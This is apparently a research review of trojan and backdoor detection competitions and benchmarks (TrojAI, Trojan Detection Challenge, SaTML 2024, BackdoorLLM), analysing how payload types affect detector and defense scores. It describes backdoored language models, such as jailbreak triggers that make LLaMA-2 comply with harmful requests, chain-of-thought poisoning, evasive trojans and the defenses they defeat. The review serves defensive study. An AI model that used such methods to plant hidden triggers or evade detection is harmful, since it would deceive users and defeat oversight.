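- *Spectral*: the trigger works only in a particular color. A red polygon might change the answer while a blue one of the same shape does nothing.

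Only the class condition makes a payload label-specific. If a polygon makes the model classify every sign as a speed limit sign, but only when the polygon is red, the payload is still all-to-one. Spatial and spectral conditions belong to the trigger. They make the trigger harder to detect, but a good score against them does not show that a detector can handle source-specific backdoors.

Reese and colleagues use NIST's term "global" in three senses. A global trigger sends every class to one target, which this report calls all-to-one. A global filter alters the whole image. In object detection, a "global effect" changes every object of one source class, which is closer to a source-specific payload.

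Every Round 4 trigger probably mapped one source class to one target, but the final report does not quite say so. It describes this "one-to-one" mapping as the simplest kind and says that the program placed up to four such triggers in a model. It also says that the team explicitly defined each trigger's source class. But the same discussion lists global triggers among the types the program explored, and it does not assign the types to particular rounds.

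The final report's later analysis of Round 4 is consistent with one source class per trigger. NIST's analysts studied how detectors responded to the models' properties, after removing any property that had the same value in every model. The number of source classes does not appear in their results for the round, which would be expected if it was always one, but they also removed properties that were closely correlated with others. The metadata for the Round 4 data, which NIST calls *image-classification-feb2021*, would settle the question.

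### Round 11 and the missing all-to-all payload

NIST ran four more years of competition after Round 4, but only one of the later detection rounds went back to image classification. Majurski (2022), in *image-classification-sep2022 (Round11) is Live on the Leaderboard*, said this round was meant to measure progress since Round 4. The models had up to about 130 classes and contained zero, one, two or four triggers. NIST's *image-classification-sep2022* again lists spatial and spectral conditions and adds a texture condition, which requires a polygon to have the right surface pattern.

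These conditions allowed NIST to give one source class more than one target. For example, a polygon on the left of a stop sign could make the model classify it as a yield sign, while an identical polygon on the right could make the model classify it as a speed limit sign. Reese and colleagues report using two targets for one source class in the program. The attacker chooses which wrong label the model gives by moving or recoloring the polygon, so the payload is not all-to-all.

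Round 11 also had many more "spurious" triggers, which the team inserted in an invalid form or put into clean models, in both cases without changing the label. A detector that reacted to any unusual polygon would falsely flag the clean models.

The folders for Round 11 contain triggered images only from the source classes. These images show which classes the attacker chose as sources, but not whether the backdoor also affects other classes. To check that, a user has to take the trigger image from the model's folder and add it to signs from the remaining classes, following the trigger's conditions.

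No image round has a documented all-to-all payload. The final report describes each image trigger as sending either every class or a specified source class to a particular target. Putting several one-to-one triggers in a model does not produce an all-to-all payload. If a red polygon turns class 2 into class 3 and a blue one turns class 5 into class 1, a detector can succeed by finding either pair, and adding the red polygon to class 5 has no effect. Even with four such triggers, a Round 11 model with 130 classes would have at most four source classes, whereas an all-to-all model would have 130.

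A team's TrojAI image results can therefore support a claim about source-specific backdoors, but not one about all-to-all backdoors. The published BackdoorBench results probably can't support a claim about source-specific backdoors.

### Text, security and language-model rounds

The distinction between payloads carries over to some of TrojAI's other tasks and has no meaning in the rest.

NIST moved to text in February 2021, when *Round5 is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2021) announced a round on sentiment classification. Round 6 used the same task. Round 7 used named entity recognition, in which a model labels words as people, places and so on. Round 8 used extractive question answering, in which a model picks out the part of a passage that answers a question. The final report's heading for Round 9 is "Summarization", but according to the NIST *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* record for that round,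 each model did one of the three earlier tasks.

Sentiment and named entity models have classes, so they can have source-specific or all-to-all backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe the triggers for these rounds, which were words and short phrases, but give no general rule for the source and target classes. Readers can check the metadata for these classes, and especially for whether a single phrase changes both positive and negative sentences, which would make a two-class sentiment model all-to-all, or whether each direction has its own phrase. Question-answering models choose a piece of text instead of a class, so "all-to-one" does not describe them well.

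In the rounds on malicious PDFs, Android apps and network traffic, the classifiers had two classes, benign and malicious. The attacker added the trigger to benign examples without changing their labels, so that the network would associate the trigger with harmless files and accept malicious ones that contained it. As with the SST-2 example in the previous section, there is only one class to attack, so the all-to-one and source-specific payloads are identical.

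A later security round, *cyber-pe-aug2024*, had more than two classes. Its models identified which packer, a tool for compressing or disguising programs, had produced a malware file. The trigger made the models more likely to assign a file to the packer "upx". This single fixed target matches an all-to-one attack, but the final report does not specify whether the trigger was meant to work on files from every other packer.

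The reinforcement-learning rounds had no classes. Their models controlled simulated agents, and in one round the trigger made an agent walk into lava instead of toward its goal. The large language models had no fixed list of answers. In an early version, the team trained a model to respond to a set phrase with a set reply. This was easy to detect because the model would complete the trigger phrase when given its first word. In the later version, a triggered model answered the user's question and then moved into an advertisement for a fictional product. Detecting that behavior is hard, but a result on it does not show whether a detector can find label-specific payloads in a classifier.

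### An effect of payload in object detection

Object-detection models find objects in a picture, draw a box around each one and name it. A trigger can make a model give the wrong name, miss an object, detect one that isn't there, or put the box in the wrong place. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023) record for Round 10 describes a training set of 144 models, half of them poisoned. All were trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

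The final report's analysis of Round 10 separates models with triggers that caused misclassification from all other models, but it does not break detection down by source class. Across 70 successful submissions, detectors gave the right verdict on 66.7% of the models with misclassification triggers and 89.1% of the others. The second figure includes clean models, so the two figures don't fairly compare kinds of backdoor.

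The same analysis has the numbers for a better estimate. Its results for trigger size cover half of all the verdicts, evidently those on backdoored models, and imply that 80% of these were correct. Half of the backdoored models had misclassification triggers. For the average to be 80%, detectors must have been correct on 93% of the other half, whose triggers did something else.

The detectors missed a third of the backdoors that changed an object's name and about 7% of those with other effects. NIST did not hold everything else constant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the gap is large, and the average AUROC of 91% for these submissions does not show it.

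In Round 9, the submissions that NIST analyzed had an average AUROC of 88%, but they were right about only 32% of models with a trigger type called "NERPhrase". That trigger type accounted for about 4% of the verdicts, so it had little effect on the overall score.

### Reading the pooled results

NIST's analysts normally counted a submission only if its AUROC was at least 85%, its cross-entropy was below 0.5 and it included predictions for more than half of the models. Their averages therefore describe the successful detectors in each round. Averages of 90% in one round and 92% in another would be weak evidence of which round was harder, since submissions that did badly in either would be missing.

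The number of teams that qualified is somewhat more informative. Two teams qualified in Round 4, ten in Round 10, six in Round 11, and only one in Round 13, which returned to object detection with both synthetic and real images. Even this comparison is rough, because NIST later kept rounds open and gave teams more time to improve.

The Round 4 and Round 11 analyses also differ on what makes detection difficult. In Round 4, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, one of the two qualifying teams, had more trouble with models that contained a single trigger. This makes sense because a detector needs to find only one trigger to give the right verdict, so a second trigger gives it another chance. In Round 11, though, the number of triggers made almost no difference. Reese and colleagues suggest that changes in the detectors and the data might explain the difference between rounds. They tried running the old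 detectors on the new models, but software updates had made the detectors incompatible.

The findings about how much poisoned data each model had are even less reliable. According to the discussion of Round 4, detection became harder as the trigger appeared in more of the training data, but the conclusion lists models with less triggered data as the difficult ones. The analysis also covered only about 300 models out of some 900 million possible combinations of settings, as its developers point out.

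Round 11's results are more useful for judging which models were hard. Detectors were right about 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of those with more. Based on the number of source–target pairs alone, one would expect the opposite. The number of pairs may still matter, because models with different numbers of classes can differ in many other ways, but the result suggests that the successful teams had found methods that could handle many classes. Detectors also did better with filter triggers than with polygon triggers. When a backdoored model had no filter trigger, accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points.

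### Scoring removal in the mitigation rounds

TrojAI's second phase, which began in 2022, added the task of removing a backdoor. Entrants received a model, and sometimes a few examples of data, and returned a repaired version. NIST ran one such competition for image classifiers, with 287 training and 24 test models, and another for language models. The main score was fidelity:

Fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before] × [clean accuracy after / clean accuracy before]

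A method that does nothing scores 0, and one that removes the backdoor completely and keeps all the model's clean accuracy scores 1, whatever the original ASR. This avoids the problem with BackdoorBench's defense effectiveness rate, which gives a perfect defense a lower score when the original attack was weaker.

Fidelity is therefore better for comparing payloads, but like any score based on ASR, it needs to be read alongside accuracy on triggered images, which the TrojAI leaderboard also tracked. The final report does not give the source and target classes for the mitigation models, so a high fidelity score from these rounds should not count as evidence about source-specific backdoors until someone checks the metadata. For language models, NIST replaced clean accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

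### The rounds in one table

NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists every dataset in order. In the table below, "metadata" means the reader needs to check `METADATA.csv` for the mapping. The Round 1 AUROC is the best submission's score on the holdout set. The other AUROCs are averages over submissions selected by NIST's analysts, who had to relax their thresholds for Round 8 and for the network-traffic round of March 2024.

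| Round or dataset | Task | Training / test models | Source and target classes | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Images | 1,000 / 100 | One target; sources: metadata | 97% |
| 2 | Images | 1,104 / 144 | One, two or all sources; one target | See leaderboard |
| 3 | Images | 1,008 / 288 | Same as Round 2 | See leaderboard |
| 4 | Images | 1,007 or 1,008 / 288 | Probably one source and one target per trigger; up to two triggers | 90% and 91% (two teams) |
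| 5 | Sentiment | 1,656 / 504 | Metadata | Not analyzed; teams solved it immediately |
| 6 | Sentiment | 48 / 480 | Metadata; up to two triggers | 91% |
| 7 | Named entities | 192 / 384 | Metadata | 90% |
| 8 | Question answering | 120 / 360 | No fixed classes | 88% |
| 9 | Three text tasks | 210 / 420 | Depends on the task; metadata | 88% |
| 10 | Object detection | 144 / 144 | Misclassification and other effects; classes: metadata | 91% |
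| 11 | Images | 288 / 216 | One source can have several targets; up to four triggers | 92% |
| 12 | Malicious PDFs | 120 / 120 | Malicious to benign | 95% |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 / 185 | Metadata | 90% |
| Question answering, August 2023 | Text | 120 / 240 | No fixed classes | 94% |
| Android apps, November 2023 | Malware | 120 / 120 | Malicious to benign | 95% |
| Network traffic, March 2024 | Malware | 384 / 48 | Malicious to benign | 81% |
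| Packers, August 2024 | Malware | 120 / 462 | Target "upx"; sources: metadata | See leaderboard |
| Reinforcement learning, four datasets | Agents | 588 / 662 | No classes | See leaderboard |
| Language models, two detection datasets | Text generation | 23 / 148 | No classes | See leaderboard |
| Image mitigation, June 2024 | Backdoor removal | 287 / 24 | Metadata | Scored by fidelity |
| Language-model mitigation, October 2024 | Backdoor removal | 2 / 21 | No classes | Scored by fidelity |

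## What the open trojan-detection competitions planted

NIST put both all-to-one and source-specific backdoors into its TrojAI image classifiers. The Trojan Detection Challenge, an open competition at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, had more networks than any TrojAI image round but only one kind of payload. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, describe all of the competition's attacks as all-to-one with a random target label.

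### Eight thousand networks, one payload

The organizers trained 8,000 networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. They used small convolutional networks for MNIST's digits, larger residual networks for the two CIFAR datasets, and vision transformers for GTSRB's traffic signs. In most tracks, half of the backdoors had patch triggers and half had blended triggers. A patch was a rectangle of random pixels whose size and position varied from network to network. A blended trigger was a pattern of random noise mixed into the whole image.

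Mazeika and colleagues also made the backdoors hard to detect. They fine-tuned a clean network to add each backdoor and penalized changes that would make it look different from clean networks. They also trained each network to ignore patterns that resembled its trigger, a property they call specificity. The real trigger still worked on images from every class, so specificity in this sense is unrelated to source-specific payloads.

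| Track | Task | Measure | Best entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tell backdoored networks from clean ones | AUROC | 99.98% (Exness) | 73.7% (Neural Cleanse) |
| Target-label prediction | Name the target class | Accuracy | 98.6% (HRI) | 55.7% (Neural Cleanse) |
| Trigger synthesis | Mark the position and shape of the patch | Overlap with the true patch | 28.4% (HRI) | 6.6% (Neural Cleanse) |
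| Evasive trojans | Plant backdoors that detectors miss | Highest AUROC of three detectors; lower is better | 49.3% (Di Tang) | 73.9% (organizers' evasive method) |
| Final round | Detect an entrant's evasive backdoors | AUROC | 100% (Di Tang and IUB) | 60.3% (Neural Cleanse) |

The overlap measure in the third row is the area that the predicted and true patches share, divided by the area they cover together.

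Neural Cleanse suits all-to-one backdoors, so an unfamiliar payload can't explain its 73.7% in the detection track. The evasive training is a likelier cause, since the best of the evasive track's three detectors had an AUROC of 94.1% on MNIST networks with ordinary backdoors and 73.9% on those made with the organizers' evasive method. A low score in this competition is evidence that a defense has trouble with well-hidden backdoors, but it isn't evidence of how well the defense handles label-specific ones.

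The random target label added some variety. In BackdoorBench's 2022 experiments the target was always class 0, so a method could in principle do well by focusing on that class. Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge had to handle any target. But changing t in G(y) = t changes only the target class, not the form of the payload.

### A task that presupposes all-to-one

In the target-label track, every network had a backdoor, and entrants had to name the class that the network would output for triggered images. Mazeika and colleagues define the task in terms of the payload, since an all-to-one attack has only one target class. Random guessing would have been right about 6% of the time, averaged over datasets with 10, 10, 100 and 43 classes, so a score of 98.6% is far above chance.

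The question has no single answer for an all-to-all network, in which every class is the target of some other class. If the organizers had added such networks and accepted any class that was a target, every guess would have been correct. If they had asked for the whole mapping, an entrant who could submit only one class would have had no way to give it. With ten classes, the form of a complete answer would depend on the payload as follows:

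| Payload | Complete answer | Number of possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | The target class | 10 |
| Source-specific, one source | The source class and the target class | 90 |
| All-to-all, next class in order | The same rule for every network | 1 |
| All-to-all, targets in any order | A target for each of the ten classes | 1,334,961 |

The last row assumes that no class keeps its own label and no two classes share a target. The usual next-class rule would make the task trivial, because an entrant who knew the payload would already know every answer. To include all-to-all networks, an organizer would have to shuffle the targets and give credit for each source class matched correctly. An entrant who named a single target for all ten classes would then score 100% on an all-to-one network and 10% on an all-to-all network.

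HRI's score is therefore good evidence that a defender who already knows that a model has an all-to-one backdoor can identify the backdoor's target, but it is not evidence that the same method could work out an unknown payload. CodaLab, which hosted the competition, also lists fewer participants for target-label prediction (72) than for detection (175).

The detection and trigger-synthesis tasks depend less on the payload. Detection scores don't involve G, and an all-to-all network with one patch trigger has one correct patch, like an all-to-one network. The organizers could have added label-specific networks to both tracks without changing the scoring, although the methods that did well might then have done worse.

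### Why entrants could not change the payload

In the evasive track, entrants received 200 attack specifications and had to train an MNIST network for each one, aiming to evade the organizers' detectors. According to *Tracks*, the organizers' rules page, each specification gave a trigger and a target label. The attack success rate had to be at least 97%. Mazeika and colleagues define this rate as the chance that the network predicts the target label on a test set in which every image has the trigger.

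Under this test, the evaluation server would have treated any label-specific backdoor as a failed attack. MNIST has roughly equal numbers of each digit, so a perfect all-to-all network would have a success rate of about 10%, because only one digit has the specified class as its target. A clean network that ignored the trigger would also have about 10%, since it would correctly classify the images that belong to the target class. A perfect source-specific network with one source digit would have about 20%, from the source digit and the target digit together.

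The rules page applies the 97% threshold to the average over the 200 networks, while Mazeika and colleagues describe it as a requirement for the networks themselves. The difference hardly matters for payloads, because a 97% average would allow at most six networks with a 10% success rate, even if all the others had a 100% success rate.

Entrants in the evasive track could not choose a payload that detectors handle badly, as an attacker outside the competition could. The track therefore measured how well they could hide an all-to-one backdoor by changing how they trained the network. Against the three best teams, the strongest detector scored AUROCs of 49.3%, 52.6% and 54.2%, all close to guessing.

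Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge one flaw in the scoring. Entrants gained by pushing some detectors' AUROCs below 50%, even though reversing such a detector's scores makes it useful. The winning attacks were still more evasive than the organizers' own after accounting for this.

### What the winning detectors establish

Some of the best detectors examined only a network's weights, not how it classified images. The Exness team computed simple summary statistics of each layer's weights and trained simple regression models to predict from the combined statistics whether the network had a backdoor. The IUB team treated the weights as a long series of numbers and trained a type of deep network designed for time series. Mazeika and colleagues call these results surprising, because a network has far more weights than an image has pixels, and a classifier with so many inputs can easily come to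 rely on irrelevant ones.

The test set had 500 backdoored and 500 clean networks, so Exness's AUROC of 99.98% means that its detector misordered only about 50 of the 250,000 possible backdoored-clean pairs. Trial and error is unlikely to explain this score, because the rules allowed each entrant only five submissions to the test set. The weight statistics may not fully explain it either. Mazeika and colleagues report that they worked well on the MNIST and CIFAR networks but do not mention the traffic-sign networks, and Exness also used trigger inversion.

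The final round was a harder test of whether such detectors work on unfamiliar backdoors. The organizers made 1,000 new MNIST networks, half of them backdoored with a method that the NJUST team had submitted to the evasive track. Neural Cleanse fell to 60.3%, and the other two baseline detectors were no better than guessing. Di Tang and IUB still reached 100%, and Exness reached 99.7%. Before the round, the organizers wrote on the rules page that they would provide no new training data and that entrants should use their existing detectors without modification. If the round went as planned, the top detectors worked on a method of hiding backdoors that they had not been trained on.

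All the backdoors that entrants trained and tested on were all-to-one, so neither round tested whether the detectors would work on a new payload. How well they would work is hard to predict, because the scores don't show which properties of the weights the detectors relied on.

The detectors may have relied on an imbalance between classes. An all-to-one backdoor gives a network a shortcut to a single class, which might leave that class with unusual weights in the last layer. An all-to-all backdoor creates a shortcut to every class, so none of them would stand out, and a detector that relied on the imbalance would do badly.

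The detectors could instead have relied on traces of the fine-tuning, or on the parts of the network that recognize the trigger. A network has to recognize the trigger whatever the payload, so such detectors might work just as well on label-specific backdoors. They might even work better on all-to-all backdoors, because the network has to combine the trigger with the image's true class, which may require larger weight changes.

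Entrants could not settle the question during the competition. The rules banned them from training additional backdoored networks, so no team could add all-to-all examples to its training data. The ban was meant to stop teams with more computing power from gaining an advantage, and the organizers enforced it by checking the winners' code.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to plant a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights, which would help defenders. The results support that conclusion for all-to-one backdoors in fairly small image classifiers. Extending it to label-specific backdoors would require training label-specific networks with the same evasive method and running the winning detectors on them, both before and after retraining the detectors on some of the new networks. A detector that failed only before retraining would have had a gap in its training data,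 while one that still failed afterwards would have a more basic problem.

### Four source-specific trojans at SaTML 2024

A smaller competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, did include source-specific backdoors. It used a single network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) had already described 12 of the network's trojans, and another four had secret triggers.

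*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists all 16 trojans with their source and target classes. It labels 12 "universal", meaning all-to-one, and four "class universal", meaning source-specific with one source class. A reader skimming the table could easily take "class universal" to mean that the trigger works on every class.

| Trigger | Kind of trigger | Source class | Target class | Success rate |
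|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green star | Patch | Wallet | Orangutan | 98% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolf | Goose | 92% |
| Jelly beans | Style of the whole image | Piggy bank | Ruler | 96% |
| Wood grain | Style of the whole image | Ladle | Capuchin monkey | 82% |

Four of the universal trojans also had patch or style triggers, so the two payloads were balanced within each of these two trigger types. The remaining eight trojans, including all four secret ones, were all-to-one and had "natural feature" triggers, which were ordinary objects that happened to be in the photograph, such as a fork or a sandwich.

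To make the four payloads source-specific, the 2023 benchmark's developers used the same technique as the TrojAI team. For every poisoned image, they included one correctly labeled image from another class that also contained the trigger. The published table gives each trojan's success rate, but not how often a green star changed the label of something other than a wallet.

The competition tested methods for identifying triggers, not for detecting whether a network contained a backdoor or which classes it affected. In the first challenge, entrants produced ten images or captions for each of the 12 published trojans, and 100 people tried to pick the correct trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people using the best method in the 2023 benchmark had chosen correctly 49% of the time. A team led by Yun set a new record. In the second challenge, entrants had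 to identify the four secret triggers by any means. Yun's team and Nicolson submitted the only two of the five entries that identified all four.

In both challenges, entrants had to identify only the trigger. An entrant who found that a strawberry could make the network output "goose" did not also have to find that this worked only on images of red wolves. The 2023 benchmark made the task easier still. When its developers tested tools that modify a source image, they supplied images from the correct source class for the source-specific trojans. A real auditor would not know the source class, and with 1,000 classes there are 999 possible sources for each target.

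The results suggest that limiting a trigger to one source class doesn't stop people from recognizing it once they know where to look. Casper and colleagues write that several methods helped people find all the patch triggers, including the green star and the strawberry. The style triggers remained difficult, but two of them were all-to-one, so the payload is unlikely to be the main reason. The secret trojans came closest in the competition to a real search, and none of them was source-specific.

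*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) lists one other major competition on image classifiers, the IEEE Trojan Removal Competition of 2023, in which 44 teams repaired backdoored models. The paper's summary does not give the competition's payloads, so the labels need checking, as they do for a benchmark suite, before the results are used as evidence about label-specific backdoors.

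### When the output is text

A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes, so its prompts usually have no "true class" for the payload to depend on. Its backdoors can still be described by whether the trigger works with every prompt and whether the output depends on the prompt. An all-to-one backdoor in a classifier works on every input and always gives the same output, but a backdoor in a language model can have one of these properties without the other.

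#### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The second Trojan Detection Challenge moved from image classifiers to language models. According to their description on CodaLab, the organizers planted 1,000 trojans in each of two models, one with 6.9 billion parameters and the other with 1.4 billion. Each trojan was a pair of text strings, a trigger and a target, and the model would output the target when given the trigger as input.

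Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), who took part, explain in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that the 1,000 trojans shared 100 target strings, with ten triggers for each. Entrants received every target string and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. They therefore knew the payloads from the start, whereas in 2022 entrants had to discover the target.

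The trigger was the entire input, with no separate question or image, so the payload could depend only on the trigger. The payload was in effect a table of 1,000 entries matching triggers to outputs. Neither "all-to-one" nor "label-specific" describes such a table, and a good score in this competition would not be evidence about either kind of payload.

The organizers averaged two measures, recall and the reverse-engineered attack success rate. Recall was the similarity between an entrant's triggers and the planted ones, based on shared words and phrases. The success rate compared the model's output for the entrant's triggers with the target string. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) reports one participant's results. The best run had a success rate of 0.987 but a recall of 0.167, while sentences picked at random from text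 similar to the known triggers had a recall of 0.14.

Entrants could thus make the model produce almost any target without finding the string that the organizers had planted, because many other strings had the same effect. They would have appeared to have nearly solved the problem if scored only on the payload, but to have achieved almost nothing if scored only on the trigger.

#### Universal backdoors at SaTML 2024

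Another SaTML 2024 competition had a payload that was supposed to work with any prompt. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024, *Competition Report*) trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2 to refuse harmful requests and planted a different trigger string in each. Adding a copy's string to the end of a request made that copy comply.

This payload resembles all-to-one because a single trigger works for every request. But the output depends on the request, since a model that complies gives different answers to questions about different crimes. Rando and colleagues prohibited triggers that always produced the same harmful text.

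Entrants had to submit one string of 5 to 15 tokens (words or parts of words) for each model. The organizers added it to every question in a hidden test set and used a separate model to rate how safe the answers were. They summed the average ratings for the five models, and a lower total meant more harmful answers. The models scored 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of 12 entries, from the team TML, scored −33.4.

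The measure scores a string by its effect, not by its similarity to the planted trigger. On one model, TML's string produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger, although the two had no tokens in common. All five models had the same type of payload, so the ranking can't show whether a method would find a trigger that worked only on requests about a particular subject, the nearest equivalent of a source-specific backdoor.

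#### Different payloads in BackdoorLLM

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, not a competition, but it uses the same triggers with several payloads, which allows a comparison that the competitions do not. It tests defenses on two of the payloads. In "targeted refusal", the trigger makes the model give a set refusal to a harmless request, and in "jailbreaking", it makes the model comply with a harmful one. The refusal payload has a fixed output, as an all-to-one payload does, while the jailbreak output varies with the request.

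The table gives the average attack success rate over five attacks on a version of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters:

| Defense | Targeted refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Storing weights at lower precision | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Removing some of the weights | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing the randomness of the output | 18.1% | 83.6% |
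| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens | 0.1% | 42.2% |
| CROW, which trains the layers to be consistent | 4.7% | 85.6% |

The undefended jailbreak figure comes from the benchmark's main table of attacks. The benchmark's table of defenses lists 96.1% instead, but the five values behind that average are identical to those for sentiment misclassification, a different payload, so they were probably copied by mistake. Judged against the main table's figure, five of the six defenses made almost no difference to the jailbreak backdoors.

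Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the fixed output. A defense can suppress a stable link between a trigger and one sentence more easily than a link to many different answers. They warn that success against refusal backdoors does not imply general robustness.

The fixed output may not be the whole explanation, because jailbreaking also has a higher baseline success rate. The backdoored models complied with about a third of harmful requests even without the trigger, compared with 21% for the original model. A defense that completely disabled the trigger could therefore still have a reported attack success rate of about 33%, which makes CleanGen's 42.2% look much better. Li and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, which would increase harmful answers for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

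Some payloads in BackdoorLLM depend on the correct answer. In its chain-of-thought attacks, the attacker puts worked examples in the prompt that teach the model to add a false reasoning step whenever it sees the trigger. On multiple-choice questions, the model is meant to give the letter after the correct one, much like the usual all-to-all rule. It is meant to give the opposite answer on yes-or-no questions and 2.1 times the correct answer on arithmetic questions.

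In these attacks, the success of such a payload depends on the model's ability. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters added the false step 82.5% of the time but reached the attacker's exact answer only 8.6% of the time. It solved 21.2% of the problems normally, so it usually had the wrong number to multiply. LLaMA-3 with 70 billion parameters solved 88.5% normally and gave the attacker's answer 84.4% of the time. A label-specific attack can therefore have a low success rate because the model doesn't know the true label, even if it responds to the trigger.

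Li and colleagues tested no defenses against these attacks because they found no public implementations. Their defense results cover payloads with a fixed output and with an open-ended one, but not a payload that changes each correct answer to a particular wrong one.

### The 2025 Trojan Horse Hunt

The European Space Agency's Trojan Horse Hunt, which ran from May to August 2025, used models that forecast spacecraft measurements. Kotowski and colleagues started from one clean model and made 45 backdoored versions, each with its own trigger. The trigger was a short pattern added to the recent measurements, and the payload made the model repeat that pattern in its forecast. If X is the recent measurements, T the trigger, f the clean model, and g the backdoored model, then g(X + T) ≈ f(X) + T.

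The outputs are time series, so there are no source or target classes. The forecast still depends on the ordinary data through f(X), but the part the attacker adds is always a copy of the trigger. Entrants knew this and the trigger's length, but not its shape or how soon the model would respond to it.

The organizers scored the 217 teams by how closely they reconstructed the 45 triggers, using the average error relative to the trigger's range of values. Because the payload repeats the trigger, entrants could look for the trigger in the forecasts as well as in the inputs. A backdoor that responded to the same pattern by predicting a steady rise in temperature would not provide that clue, and none of the 45 models had such a backdoor.

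## Which defenses lose strength when the payload changes

Most backdoor defenses look for a side effect of the backdoor, such as a class that images can be pushed into with unusually small changes, or a set of training images that the network learns unusually fast. Some of these side effects arise only because the network assigns every triggered image to one class. A defense that relies on them can remove almost every all-to-one backdoor and still miss an all-to-all backdoor with the same trigger.

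### Six defenses and five payloads

Wang, Tian and colleagues tested this by varying the payload in their white-square experiment, which used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate. They used 1, 2, 5, 8 or 10 target classes. With 10 targets, the all-to-all case, they mapped each class to the next one. With 2, 5 or 8 targets, they chose the mapping at random. They ran every combination of payload and defense five times.

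The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the ASR after each defense, in percent. ABL stands for Anti-Backdoor Learning, and V&B for The Victim and the Beneficiary.

| X | No defense | Neural Cleanse | ABL | V&B | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all-to-one) | 97.4 ± 0.1 | 6.0 ± 9.2 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 12.1 ± 10.2 | 0.6 ± 0.6 | 1.3 ± 0.7 |
| 2 | 89.2 ± 1.5 | 90.3 ± 0.6 | 86.0 ± 4.1 | 4.6 ± 5.7 | 46.6 ± 12.0 | 5.9 ± 8.6 | 79.3 ± 17.6 |
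| 5 | 87.6 ± 1.2 | 86.0 ± 2.2 | 78.4 ± 5.3 | 58.9 ± 13.2 | 53.9 ± 12.0 | 43.0 ± 35.6 | 71.5 ± 18.5 |
| 8 | 87.4 ± 0.6 | 87.8 ± 0.5 | 81.2 ± 3.0 | 85.7 ± 6.0 | 68.8 ± 4.2 | 51.6 ± 34.0 | 47.1 ± 40.4 |
| 10 (all-to-all) | 86.7 ± 0.5 | 86.4 ± 1.5 | 79.0 ± 3.7 | 85.4 ± 1.5 | 73.3 ± 4.6 | 72.5 ± 9.1 | 5.8 ± 10.1 |

Every defense worked against the all-to-one backdoor, but none worked for every number of target classes. With more than one target class, only three of the 24 averages were below 20% (V&B and IBD-PSC with two targets, and Fine-Pruning with ten), and 14 were above 70%.

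Some of the averages combine very different runs. Fine-Pruning left an average ASR of 47.1% with eight targets, but the standard deviation over five runs was 40.4, so it removed the backdoor almost completely in some runs and barely affected it in others. IBD-PSC varied nearly as much with five and eight targets. Neural Cleanse and ABL failed more consistently, with standard deviations of at most 5.3.

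The experiment covers one small dataset, one network and one trigger. The published table leaves out clean accuracy after each defense. The choice of mapping also affects the attack success rate, which Wang and colleagues raised by up to 28% by choosing the targets more carefully.

### One unusually small trigger

Neural Cleanse searches for a small trigger for each class, then checks the results for an outlier. Changing the payload can defeat either step.

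An all-to-all backdoor defeats the search for a small change that sends images from every other class to one target class. On CIFAR-10, the white square sends only images of class 3 to class 4, so it works on one-ninth of the images in the search for class 4. The search has to find a larger change that also works on the other eight classes. When Wang and colleagues compared the sizes of the recovered triggers, the target class of the all-to-one model stood out clearly. In each of the other models, all ten classes needed changes of roughly similar size.

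Neural Cleanse then classifies the model as clean and doesn't repair it, so the all-to-all ASR barely changed, from 86.7% before the defense to 86.4% after it. These figures reflect a failure to detect the backdoor and don't measure how well the repair step would have worked after a successful detection.

An attack with many triggers can defeat the outlier test even when the search still works, as in the traffic-sign experiments described earlier. *Defense Against Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks*, an anonymous conference-style manuscript, makes the same argument about an attack with separate triggers for seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, where a small trigger is no longer unusual because most classes have one.

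The manuscript proposes replacing the outlier test with a check on each recovered trigger. The defender adds the trigger to a fresh set of images and measures the entropy of the predicted classes, which is low if most predictions fall in one class and high if they are spread evenly. For ten classes and a trigger that works 90% of the time, the formula gives a cutoff of 0.79 bits, and any trigger that scores below it counts as a backdoor. A perfect all-to-all trigger would spread the predictions for a balanced set of images evenly over the ten classes, giving the maximum entropy of 3.32 bits, so a defense designed for several targets can still miss a label-specific payload.

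The One-to-N comparison described earlier used IBD-PSC, which examines one image at a time and does not need one class to stand out as an outlier. Wang and colleagues conclude from this comparison that many defenses against all-to-one attacks should also work on attacks with several triggers. Their conclusion holds for IBD-PSC but not for the outlier test in Neural Cleanse.

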